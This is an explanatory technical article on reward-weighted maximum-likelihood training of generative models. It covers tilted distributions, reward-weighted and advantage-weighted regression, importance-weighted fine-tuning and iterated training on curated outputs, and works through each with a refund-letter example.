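# Reward-Weighted and Unweighted Training of Generative Models, and the Goals They Induce

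## Maximum-likelihood training and what a weight does

A generative model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that represents a probability distribution over possible outputs and draws samples from it. The outputs can be sentences, images, molecules or the movements of a robot arm. Developers usually train such a model by maximum likelihood, which means they adjust its parameters to make the probability it assigns to a collection of examples as high as possible. Every example counts equally. The trained model produces outputs typical of the collection, including its mistakes.

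Reward-weighted training keeps this procedure but counts each example in proportion to a weight that grows with how well the example turned out. This shifts the model's output towards what has worked. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this on language models that would otherwise pick up offensive comments and private data from internet text. In *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020) used a version of it to search for molecules with high scores on a chemical design benchmark.

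### The unweighted case

The standard setting, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, lay it out, starts from examples x that come out of some process in the world. The probabilities of that process, p(x), are the data distribution. Nobody can write p(x) down; the designer has a finite sample from it and wants a model distribution m(x) that comes close. (A spam filter, by contrast, only maps an input to a label and has no need to know how likely the input was.)

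A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of a text is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Maximum likelihood training adds up the log-probabilities of all the texts in the dataset and looks for the parameters that maximize the total. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the dominant approach to both pretraining and fine-tuning language models.

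Suppose a shop keeps an archive of letters in which customers ask for refunds. Of these letters 70% are angry, 25% are polite requests, and 5% are documented claims, with a receipt and a photograph of the fault. Ignore everything about a letter except its kind. A candidate model is then just three shares, and its average log-probability on the archive takes a line of arithmetic:

- A model that writes the three kinds equally often gets −1.099.
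- A model that writes 40% angry, 39% polite and 21% documented letters gets −0.955.
- A model that matches the archive at 70/25/5 gets −0.746, and no other split does better.

A model that wrote only documented claims would have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, because it would give zero probability to some letters in the archive. Plain maximum likelihood therefore penalizes a model for writing better letters than the customers did.

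The general reason goes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖m) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)]

Splitting the logarithm turns this into Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log m(x). The first sum depends only on the data, and the second is the average log-probability that training maximises, so maximising likelihood is the same problem as minimising this divergence. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore p(x) itself. In the letter example, the shortfalls of the two worse candidates, 0.353 and 0.209, are their KL divergences.

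The divergence penalizes omissions much more heavily than additions. If the model's support (the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability) leaves out anything in the data, the divergence is infinite. Lai and colleagues point out that training on it forces the model to cover everything in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that giving probability to outputs nobody ever wrote increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for the real ones.

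### Adding a reward

A reward is a number that scores an output. Suppose an angry letter earns 0 (no refund), a polite request 1 (a partial refund) and a documented claim 2 (a full refund), and that all letters of the same kind earn the same reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from scores without being given the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a sequence of actions, often with later rewards discounted slightly. Eysenbach and Zhang (2025) stress in *Generative AI Meets Reinforcement Learning* that a policy is one kind of generative model, whose outputs are actions. The letter-writer is a policy if the situation is a faulty kettle and the action is a letter.

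Eysenbach and Zhang also warn that a policy trained by mimicry can only be as good as the people it copies. For a mixed population the limit is somewhat stricter, because a faithful model of the archive reproduces the customers' average, 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35, however good the best of them were.

Now multiply each letter's log-probability by a weight w(x), so that training maximises Σ p(x) w(x) log m(x). Let Z stand for Σ p(x) w(x), the average weight, and define

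q(x) = p(x) w(x) / Z

Dividing by Z makes q sum to one, so q is a probability distribution, usually called the tilted distribution. The weighted objective equals Z × Σ q(x) log m(x), which is the unweighted objective with q in place of p, multiplied by a constant. By the same argument as in the previous section, the optimum is q. *Fenchel Tilting* (Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov, 2026) gives the same identity for image and molecule generators, where weighting the examples in an ordinary training loss is equivalent to using the unweighted loss on a different target distribution.

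Weighting does not require changing the training code. *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) describes sampling a new dataset from the old one with replacement, with each example's probability proportional to its weight, and then training on it without weights. Some examples appear many times in the new dataset and others not at all. Either way, the reward only determines how strongly each example influences the parameters, and the network never receives it as an input.

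The common choice of weight is exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is a constant called the temperature. The exponential form is derived in reward-weighted regression, but here it is just a convenient function that grows with r. At β = 1, an angry letter has weight 1, a polite one about 2.72 and a documented one about 7.39. Multiplying these weights by the letters' shares in the archive gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing each product by their sum, 1.75, gives the tilted distribution.

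| Kind of letter | Reward | Share of the data | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% |
| Polite | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% |
| Documented | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% |
| **Mean reward** | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 |

The split of 40/39/21, which plain maximum likelihood marked down a moment ago, is now the best attainable.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so adding 10 to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies all the exponential weights by the same factor. A very large β makes the weights nearly equal, so the trained model reproduces the data distribution, and as β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the documented claims. An angry letter's weight stays above zero for every positive β, and a model trained to the exact optimum at β = 0.5 still writes one about one time in eight.

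Removing the angry letters entirely requires filtering, which is weighting with only two values, 1 for keep and 0 for drop. The filtered archive is 83% polite and 17% documented, with a mean reward of 1.17, but filtering discards 70% of the data. Tripp and colleagues reject filtering when data are scarce because neural networks overfit small datasets. They instead weight each example by its rank, and a single parameter adjusts the weighting from equal weights for all examples to all the weight on the best one.

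### Frequencies change, the repertoire does not

Applying the same weight to every example in a group changes how often the model produces examples of that kind, but not what those examples are like. If a third of the documented claims in the archive open with "To whom it may concern", a third of the weighted model's documented claims will too, because all documented claims received the same weight.

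Reward weighting also makes anything that happens to accompany high reward more frequent. If most of the customers who kept their receipts had bought washing machines, the weighted model writes more about washing machines, even though no refund depended on them. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives a continuous example, in which data in two bell-shaped clusters is tilted by an exponential reward. The result still has two clusters, but their relative sizes change, and the new ratio depends on the strength of the tilt. A designer who wanted better examples from both clusters in the original proportions would therefore not get them.

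The support of the original distribution also limits what weighting can do. Suppose a letter that cites the relevant consumer statute would win the refund plus compensation, for a reward of 5, but no customer has ever written one. At β = 0.5 its weight would be exp(10), about 22,000, but its original probability is 0, so its probability in the tilted distribution is also 0. No choice of reward or temperature changes this, and the letter-writer's mean reward cannot exceed 2. Bobrin and colleagues build this restriction into their set-up by considering only targets that put no probability where the original model has none.

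However, weighting can make a behavior much more common if it is rare in the data rather than absent. If one letter in 100,000 had cited the statute, the same weight would raise that share to about one in 25. A skill that seems new in a weighted model may therefore have been there before, but too rare for anyone to notice.

### What real networks do differently

So far p(x) has been the true distribution of letters, but a training run has only the archive. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) explains that with a finite dataset and no restriction on the model, the distribution that maximises likelihood puts all its probability on the training examples. A letter-writing model that reached this optimum could not produce a new angry letter, let alone a new kind of letter. Diffusion models generate by removing noise step by step from a random starting point, and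 according to *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026), an optimal one likewise can output only its training data.

Real models do write new letters, so they must be missing the optimum in some useful way. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, sort the proposed explanations into three groups: the network may be too small for the dataset, the optimisation may stop or settle before copying begins, or the architecture may favour some patterns over others. They consider it largely settled that big models do not copy everything because the training time before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and developers stop long before then. They think it is still an open question what a model has learned by that point. In their own runs, which used between 2,048 and 16,384 small images, copying began later with more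 images and earlier with larger networks.

Pham reports something similar for text. He corrupted sentences and had small language diffusion models repair them. With little training data, the models restored sentences from the training set but often changed even the intact words in unseen sentences. With enough data, they restored both about equally well. These models are all far smaller than commercial systems, so the thresholds will not carry over, but the effect of adding data probably will.

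This complicates both lessons about weights. The support limit becomes less strict, because a network that has learned about receipts from some letters and about kettles from others can write a documented claim about a kettle when no customer ever sent one. It might even produce the statute letter, if its earlier training covered consumer law. But the reward does not directly select these new outputs. They depend on the architecture, the optimiser and what the examples have in common, and the weights influence them only by changing which examples dominate.

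Strong weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A thousand letters from the archive are equivalent to about 580 equally weighted ones at β = 1 and about 170 at β = 0.5. Marion and Wu found that copying starts earlier with smaller datasets, so strong weighting presumably makes it start earlier too, with the model repeating the few documented claims word for word.

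### Imitation or a goal

When does the move from typical outputs to successful ones amount to giving the model a goal? (The word has several senses, and some of the disagreement is about which one people mean.)

The identity for weighted training supplies a good argument for "never", at least in the simplest case. Suppose a second shop has better-organised customers, and its archive happens to hold 13% angry, 35% polite and 52% documented letters. Unweighted training on that archive has the same optimum as weighted training at β = 0.5 on the first shop's archive, even though only the weighted training uses a reward. If the unweighted model merely imitates its customers, then the weighted model also merely imitates customers, though hypothetical ones.

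However, the argument assumes exactness and a single pass over a fixed archive. A real network has to generalize from its examples to new complaints. "Attach the evidence" and "write whatever gets the money" fit the successful letters equally well, and they lead to different letters only in cases the archive does not cover, such as a customer who has lost the receipt and could forge one. The formula for q does not determine which of the two a network learns.

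Developers also tend to repeat the procedure, adding new outputs to the data and training again. Tripp and colleagues write that weighting and retraining together turn the generative model from a passive decoder into "an active participant in the optimization process". In their system, a separate search procedure picks the candidates and an outside function scores them, so the whole loop pursues high scores, and the generative model is one component of it.

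## Reward-weighted regression

In 1997 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed doing reinforcement learning with expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical procedure for fitting a model when some of the information is missing. Their method treats the reward as a probability of success. If the refund rewards are halved, an angry letter succeeds with probability 0, a polite request with probability 0.5 and a documented claim with probability 1. The expectation step takes a successful letter from the archive whose kind wasn't recorded and works out how likely it is to be of each kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was a documented claim is 0.05 × 1 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1), about 29%, and the probability that it was a polite request is about 71%. The maximisation step then fits a model to these probabilities by maximum likelihood. This is weighted training with the reward as the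 weight, and it gives a letter-writer that produces about 71% polite requests and 29% documented claims.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, needed something that would work on physical robots. The existing algorithms were too slow, did not scale to complex robots, or depended on trying out random policies, which is infeasible on a real machine. In a companion paper, Peters and Schaal describe how they generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework, reduced learning from immediate rewards to a weighted regression problem, and added an adaptive transformation of the reward to speed up convergence. Some transformation is necessary anyway if rewards can be negative, because a negative number cannot serve as a probability. (The word "regression" fits robot control, where a policy often outputs a target movement plus bell-shaped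 noise. Maximising likelihood then amounts to minimising squared error.)

The transformation in common use today is the exponential. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, write the algorithm in that form, and one round of it goes as follows:

1. Let the current policy act, and record each situation, each action and the return that followed.
2. Give each recorded action the weight exp(R/β), where R is the return and β the temperature.
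3. Fit a new policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood with these weights.
4. Throw the data away and start again with the new policy.

A designer who has only a fixed archive of letters does steps 2 and 3 once. The next section covers what happens over many rounds.

### Where the exponential comes from

Suppose the designer wants letters that earn a lot but still resemble what customers write. One way to put this is to give every candidate model m a score, its mean reward minus a charge for departing from the archive p:

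score(m) = Σ m(x) r(x) − β KL(m‖p)

Here β is the price of each unit of divergence. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

score(m) = −β Σ m(x) log [ m(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The denominator is the tilted distribution q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, apart from the missing constant Z. Putting Z back in leaves

score(m) = β log Z − β KL(m‖q)

The first term does not depend on m, so the best model is the one with no divergence from q, which is q itself. The exponential weight thus follows from the charge for divergence. At β = 1, three letter-writers score as follows:

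- A copy of the archive earns 0.35 on average and pays nothing, for a score of 0.35.
- The 40/39/21 split earns 0.81 and pays 0.25, for a score of 0.56. This is β log Z, the highest score possible.
- A writer of nothing but documented claims earns 2 but pays 3.00, for a score of −1.00.

Peng and colleagues derive the same formula by capping the divergence instead of penalizing it. They look for the policy with the largest expected improvement over the one that collected the data, subject to a cap on the average KL divergence between the two. They need the cap because they estimate the improvement from situations the old policy encountered, and a very different policy would encounter different ones. In their derivation, β is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the cap, so a tighter cap corresponds to a larger β. In practice, they fix β by hand, whereas Peters and Schaal adjusted it during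 training, and find that this also works.

So far m could be any distribution, but a neural network can only represent some distributions, so a second step must pick the network closest to q. Peng and colleagues choose the network that minimises KL(q‖m), which, as in the previous section, is the same as maximising the weighted log-likelihood. This is how the penalised objective leads to weighted maximum likelihood.

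The weight depends only on the reward's value, so the reward can come from a physics simulator with no available gradients. Keramati, Kirchen and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *A Reward-Directed Diffusion Framework for Generative Design Optimization*, where they start from the same penalised objective and fine-tune a diffusion model of ship hulls and aerofoils by reward-weighted maximum likelihood. They report hulls with more than 25% less resistance, but they also used the reward to steer sampling from the fine-tuned model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

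### Covering the target or settling on part of it

The derivation used the KL divergence in both directions. The score falls as KL(m‖q) rises, whereas the fit minimises KL(q‖m). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raises the score directly, so it minimises KL(m‖q). If the network can represent q exactly, both procedures have the same optimum. Otherwise they can produce quite different distributions.

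Suppose a letter-writing model is too simple to make a letter's closing depend on its opening, so it chooses independently whether each is firm or friendly. Suppose also that consistent letters get refunds, while mixed ones seem insincere and mostly fail, so that the tilted distribution is 49% firm throughout, 49% friendly throughout, and 1% for each of the two mixtures.

- Minimising KL(q‖m) makes the model match how often each opening and each closing occurs in q, which is half the time. Since it picks them independently, half of its letters are mixed.
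- Minimising KL(m‖q) gives a model that writes about 95% firm letters and about 5% mixed ones. (An equally good solution is friendly nearly throughout.) It has all but abandoned one of the two styles that work.

The weighted fit therefore fails by writing letters that hardly any successful customer would have written, while reinforcement learning fails by losing variety. These behaviours are usually called mode-covering and mode-seeking. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the divergence as a penalty to keep a fine-tuned language model close to the original, and found that the mode-covering direction gave better scores on three medical benchmarks. Fitting q is a somewhat different task, so this result does not settle which direction is better here.

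The choice matters most for small policies with rigid output distributions, such as a robot controller whose actions follow a single bell curve. If the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the covering fit aims at the middle, where the obstacle is. A large language model can make each token depend on all the earlier ones, so it is much less prone to this problem, but it still has to compromise when its capacity or data is limited.

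KL(q‖m) is also more practical, because it is an average over q, which the designer can estimate by weighting the letters in the archive. The reverse divergence is an average over the model's own letters, so estimating it requires generating new letters and finding out what each one earns.

### A lower bound on the mean reward

A different argument for weighted training needs no penalty and no temperature. Let J be the model's mean reward, and write R(x) for a reward that is never negative. As long as the model writes only letters that also occur under p,

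J = Σ m(x) R(x) = Σ p(x) [m(x)/p(x)] R(x)

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1 (the logarithm's curve lies below its tangent there). Applying this to the ratio m(x)/p(x) gives

J ≥ Σ p(x) R(x) [1 + log (m(x)/p(x))] = Σ p(x) R(x) log m(x) + constant

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood weighted by R, so maximising it raises a lower bound on the mean reward J. The bound equals J when m = p, so any model that raises the bound above its value at m = p must have a higher mean reward than the archive.

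For the refund letters, the lower bound on the mean reward starts at 0.35. Dayan and Hinton's construction gives the model that maximises this bound, a 71/29 split with a bound of 0.79 and a true mean reward of 1.29. A model that writes only documented claims gets the maximum mean reward of 2, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives polite requests zero probability. Training on the bound therefore reliably improves on the data but stops well short of the best policy.

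Unlike the exponential weights, the bound also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward turns 0, 1 and 2 into 10, 11 and 12, and the optimal split becomes 68/27/6, close to that of the original archive. One can replace R with exp(R/β) in the inequality, but this gives a lower bound on the mean of exp(R/β) rather than on the mean reward, and the difference matters when luck affects the outcome.

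*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies the bound to supervised fine-tuning, which developers commonly use to adapt language models. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer continues maximum-likelihood training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Someone has usually filtered that set by checking answers or removing bad writing. Let R be 1 for an example that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The failed examples then drop out of the sum, leaving the ordinary log-likelihood of the examples that passed. Fine-tuning on filtered data is therefore reward-weighted regression with a two-valued reward.

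They extend this to graded quality by using several thresholds and including an example once for each threshold it exceeds. In the refund archive, with thresholds just above 0 and just above 1, a polite request would count once and a documented claim twice, which gives the 71/29 split again.

### Correcting for the distance from the data

The bound gets looser as the model moves away from the distribution that produced the data. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The left lever yields a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the right lever does so on every pull. An experimenter pulls both equally often and keeps only the rewarded pulls. The right lever appears twice as often as the left in this data, so a model fitted to it pulls right two thirds of the time and is rewarded 5/6 of the time. This beats the experimenter's 3/4, but the model still pulls the worse lever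 a third of the time.

Their correction brings in an auxiliary distribution h(x), which the developer may choose freely. Multiplying and dividing by h before applying the inequality gives

J ≥ Σ p(x) [h(x)/p(x)] R(x) log m(x) + constant

The extra factor h(x)/p(x) is an importance weight, and this lower bound equals J when h equals m. So the developer sets h to a slightly outdated copy of the model and updates the copy during training. Examples that the model has come to produce more often than the original source did then get more weight. If the model is refit exactly each time, the odds in favour of the right lever are 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, and so on until the model never pulls left. The importance weights have the same effect as repeatedly collecting pulls from the newest model and filtering them, but they require no new data.

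The weights can also become extremely large or small, because each is a ratio of two text probabilities, and the probability of a long text is a product of thousands of token probabilities. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and shrink the ratios for individual tokens before combining them. They acknowledge that unrestricted weights could discard too much of the data, and that in the lever example the model collapses onto a single action that happens to be the right one.

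The main test used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which other researchers had selected from 59,000 candidates. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for American school pupils, MATH 500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

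| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, model made to think longer | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three problems. The paper's text gives the advantage as up to 7%, which does not match its table. Qin and Springenberg took most of the baseline figures from the earlier researchers' paper and did not rerun the baselines. Most of the improvement over the starting model comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

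It is also unclear why the correction should help here. In the lever example it works because the filtered data contain repeated attempts at the same choice, and their frequencies indicate which lever fails more often. A set of 1,000 solutions to different questions has hardly any such repetition. Qin and Springenberg also did not have the weights of the model that wrote the solutions, so they used their own starting model in place of p, which the argument for the bound does not strictly cover. The importance weights may help for a different reason than the one in the derivation, such as by concentrating training on solutions that suit the model.

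On simulated robots, importance weighting helped with some datasets. When the data came from a walking robot that was still learning, it raised the normalised score from 66.2 with graded filtering alone to 75.8. With data from expert policies, it made practically no difference. In a simulated kitchen, where Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned on a small set of good demonstrations, ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.6, graded filtering 58.2 and the importance-weighted version 61.8, though the last two are within each other's error margins.

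Zhu and colleagues tested the method against their own competing one and found no advantage for it over ordinary fine-tuning. With LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller and older model, importance weighting averaged 33.0 on medical questions, against 33.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 25.7 on programming tasks, against 26.4. Training took 8.3 hours instead of about half an hour. These results don't refute the method, because researchers don't always tune competing methods carefully. But the evidence that the correction improves language models comes from only one dataset and one starting model.

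### Comparing an action with the average

So far, the letter example has involved only a faulty kettle. Suppose the shop also sells washing machines, for which the three kinds of letter earn 8, 9 and 10. At β = 1, an angry letter about a washing machine has weight exp(8), about 2,981, and a documented claim about a kettle has weight exp(2), about 7.4. The worst washing-machine letter therefore counts roughly 400 times as much as the best kettle letter, only because washing machines cost more.

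The common factor would not affect a network with unlimited capacity and data, because the network could fit each situation separately and the factor would cancel. A real network shares its parameters between situations, so here nearly all of its training would go toward writing about washing machines, including writing angrily about them.

Peng and colleagues fix this by subtracting a baseline V(s), the average return in situation s. The difference R − V(s) is called the advantage, and the weight becomes exp((R − V(s))/β). If both products have the archive's 70/25/5 mix of letters, the baselines are 0.35 and 8.35. The advantages are then −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65 for both products, and the weights are 0.70, 1.92 and 5.21, so kettles and washing machines now count equally.

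Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) builds this into a loop:

1. Run the current policy, and add what happened to a buffer that keeps the 50,000 most recent steps. Each round adds about 2,000.
2. Fit a network V(s) to the returns in the buffer by least squares.
3. Compute the weight exp((R − V(s))/β) for each action in the buffer, and cut off any weight above a fixed maximum.
4. Fit the policy to the buffer by weighted maximum likelihood, and go back to step 1.

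Unlike plain reward-weighted regression, the loop keeps old data, so the buffer holds actions from a mixture of past policies. Peng and colleagues extend their derivation to show that the update still improves on this mixture while staying near it. A large buffer changes slowly, so the policy does too, which makes training more stable but slower. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) notes that V estimates the returns of the policies that collected the data. A positive advantage therefore means that an action did better than the buffer's average, which may be easy for the current policy to beat late in training.

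Peng and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that the buffer and the baseline mattered most. Removing the baseline restores the weights of ordinary reward-weighted regression, and performance dropped noticeably when they did this. This supports the washing-machine argument, since the baseline would make no difference with exact arithmetic and an unlimited network.

Some imbalance between situations remains even with the baseline. The exact target in each situation is divided by a constant Z(s), the average weight there, but the training objective that Peng and colleagues derive omits this division. With advantages, the average weight is 1 in a situation where every action earns the same, and 1.23 for the kettles. Situations where the choice of action affects the outcome more therefore count somewhat more in training, and much more when β is small. Arguably, training effort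 should go to these situations, but their extra weight is an unintended side effect.

AWR also works on a fixed dataset, which replaces the buffer. Peng and colleagues call this "an advantage-weighted form of behavioral cloning", where behavioural cloning means unweighted maximum likelihood on recorded actions. They point out that the policy trains only on recorded actions, so it is less vulnerable to wrong estimates of how well untried actions would do.

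### Weights that can be negative

An exponential weight is always positive, so even a terrible letter pulls the model slightly towards writing similar ones. Policy-gradient methods, the most common family in reinforcement learning, can give bad outcomes negative weights. They draw samples from the current model and change its parameters in the direction that increases the sum of (r − b) log m(x), where b is a baseline. With b = 0.35, the weights on the three kinds of letter are −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65. Angry letters have the negative weight, so each one sampled pushes down the probability of writing it again.

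In *Advantage Weighted Matching*, Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026) use signed weights of this sort to train image generators. Their method is a policy gradient, not a variant of AWR, despite the similar name. For each generated image, it multiplies the diffusion pretraining loss by that image's advantage. On one measure of image preference, it matched the score of an earlier policy-gradient method with about 1/35 of the computation. They attribute the speed to less noisy training targets, so the comparison provides little evidence about signed weights themselves.

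In a policy gradient, the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its expected value, as Xue and colleagues explain. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so if every sample from the model's own distribution has the same weight, their contributions to the gradient cancel on average. Subtracting a constant from all the weights therefore doesn't change the expected gradient. In AWR, by contrast, the baseline is inside an exponential, so it multiplies the weights and changes how much one situation counts relative to another.

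The same cancellation makes the two kinds of weight more similar than they look. Suppose a fresh batch of the model's own letters has exponential weights of 0.70, 1.92 and 5.21. Subtracting the average weight, 1.23, from each doesn't change the expected update for the first small step of training, but it gives the angry letters a weight of −0.53. The first step of reward-weighted regression on fresh samples is therefore a policy-gradient step with exp(R/β) as the reward.

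They part ways when training continues on the same letters. With weights that are never negative, the process has a definite end point, the tilted distribution, and the model approaches it and stops. With signed weights and a fixed archive there is no end point, because the term −0.35 log m(x) for the angry letters grows without limit as their probability goes to zero. Something else has to stop the process, such as a penalty, a clipping rule or a regular supply of new samples. (With new samples the push fades by itself, since a model that no longer writes angry letters no longer gets punished for them.)

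Signed weights make better use of failures, but a failure only shows what to avoid. Lowering the probability of a bad letter raises the probability of others, and in a real network these can include letters that nobody ever wrote or scored. A weighted fit is more conservative in this respect, because all of its examples are letters to imitate.

### How many examples the weights leave

The formula for the effective sample size,

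(Σw)² / Σw²

comes from the variance of an average. If n independent measurements each have variance v, their plain average has variance v/n, and their weighted average has variance v × Σw²/(Σw)². The formula gives the number of equally weighted measurements that would be just as precise.

For a thousand refund letters at β = 1, the weights sum to 700 × 1 + 250 × 2.72 + 50 × 7.39, or about 1,749, and their squares to about 5,277, which gives the 580 of the previous section. The same calculation for other weights gives:

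| Weight | Effective number of letters | Mean reward of the optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 0.35 |
| exp(r/β), β = 1 | 580 | 0.81 |
| Filtering out angry letters | 300 | 1.17 |
| The reward itself | 272 | 1.29 |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | 170 | 1.38 |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.25 | 60 | 1.91 |

As β shrinks further, the effective number approaches 50, which is the number of documented claims, and the mean reward approaches 2. The last column assumes that the model reaches its optimum, which becomes less plausible as the effective number falls and memorisation starts earlier.

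A single extreme reward can do far more harm than a low temperature. Suppose the thousand letters at β = 0.5 are joined by one that cites the consumer statute and has a reward of 5. Its weight is about 22,000, four times the combined weight of all the other letters, and the effective sample size drops from 170 to 1.5. Peng and colleagues introduced the maximum weight in step 3 of AWR because occasional huge weights made their gradients explode. With a cap of 100, the effective sample size returns to 167, but the statute letter's share of the tilted distribution falls from 81% to just under 2%. The cap protects the model from a fluke, but it also removes most of what the model could have learned from a letter that deserved its high reward.

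## Repeated rounds and stronger weights

So far the letter-writer has learned only from letters that customers wrote. Once it can write its own, a developer can send those to the shop, record what they earn, weight them and train again. If every fit is exact, the first round gives a distribution proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β). The second round multiplies this by exp(r(x)/β) again, so after n rounds the model's distribution is proportional to

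p(x) exp(n r(x)/β)

Running n rounds of reward-weighted training at temperature β gives the same result as running one round at temperature β/n. Repeating a mild weighting therefore pushes the model towards high reward as much as applying a correspondingly stronger one once.

| Rounds at β = 1 | Equivalent single β | Angry | Polite | Documented | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 |
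| 1 | 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.06% | 3% | 97% | 1.97 |

With finite data, the two routes differ. One round at β = 0.2 leaves a thousand archive letters with an effective sample size of about 53. Over five rounds at β = 1, with a thousand fresh letters each time, the effective sample size never falls below 580. However, somebody has to send and score four thousand new letters, and any error in one fit passes into the next round's data.

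The equivalence also requires that an output's reward not depend on later outputs. Suppose a claim takes two letters, and the first, which asks for an inspection, earns nothing unless the second encloses the inspector's report. In a single round with stronger weights, the first letter's weight depends on how well customers in the archive followed it up. Over several rounds the follow-ups improve, so asking for an inspection earns more than it did in the archive, and its weight rises.

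### Convergence to the best policy

Dayan and Hinton's argument guarantees that each round improves the mean reward or leaves it unchanged, which still allows the process to get stuck. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that under certain conditions it doesn't. They weight by the return itself and not by its exponential. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s, Q(s,a) for the expected return after taking that action and then following the current policy, and V(s) for the average of Q over the policy's actions. One exact round gives

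new π(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s)

The proof has roughly three parts.

1. Taking one action from the new policy and then continuing with the old one yields V(s) plus the variance of Q(s,a) divided by V(s). A variance cannot be negative, so no situation gets worse. The values rise every round, and since rewards are bounded they must approach a limit.
2. Each round multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two actions by the ratio of their Q values. Once the Q values are near their limits, an action that is worse in the limit loses ground by at least a fixed factor per round, so its probability shrinks to zero.
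3. The limiting policy therefore takes only the actions that are best according to the limiting values. Štrupl and colleagues show that these values really are the policy's own, which means they satisfy Bellman's optimality equation. Only the values of an optimal policy do that.

The theorem needs positive rewards, a discount on later rewards, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the situation and the action. The initial policy must also give every action some probability, which is the same support limit as before. The most demanding assumptions are that the policy can take any form and that the Q values are exact. With neural networks, Štrupl and colleagues expect a local optimum at best. They demonstrated the method on a small maze, where it reached the optimal policy from 100 random starting points.

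Convergence can be slow, and its speed depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the refund letters earn 1, 2 and 3 (adding 1 makes all the rewards positive), documented claims pass 97% in the thirteenth round. If the letters earn 10, 11 and 12, reaching that level takes 59 rounds. The exponential weight avoids this dependence, but the theorem doesn't cover that weight. Štrupl and colleagues show that a non-linear transformation of the return can change which policy is optimal, contrary to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal. The transformation doesn't change the optimal policy for the refund letters, because letters of the same kind always earn the same reward.

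### People who pick their favourites

A developer can run this loop without writing down a reward. Midjourney, an image-generation service, shows four images for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models can train on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when models are repeatedly trained on data selected this way.

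If a user who sees K outputs picks each with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is a hidden reward representing the user's taste, then the distribution of picks approaches the tilted distribution at β = 1 as K grows. Training on t rounds of picks then gives the same model as maximising the hidden reward with a KL penalty at β = 1/t, even though each round uses only maximum likelihood on the outputs people chose.

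Selection pressure is weaker when there are few options. If customers choose between two draft letters, documented claims rise from 5% to 8% in one round, compared with 21% when they choose among very many drafts. With K options, no output can become more than K times as frequent in one round, because only one option is picked from each set of K.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the mean of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The mean stops rising only when all the model's outputs have the same reward. If the highest-reward outputs had nonzero probability at the start, the model converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs.

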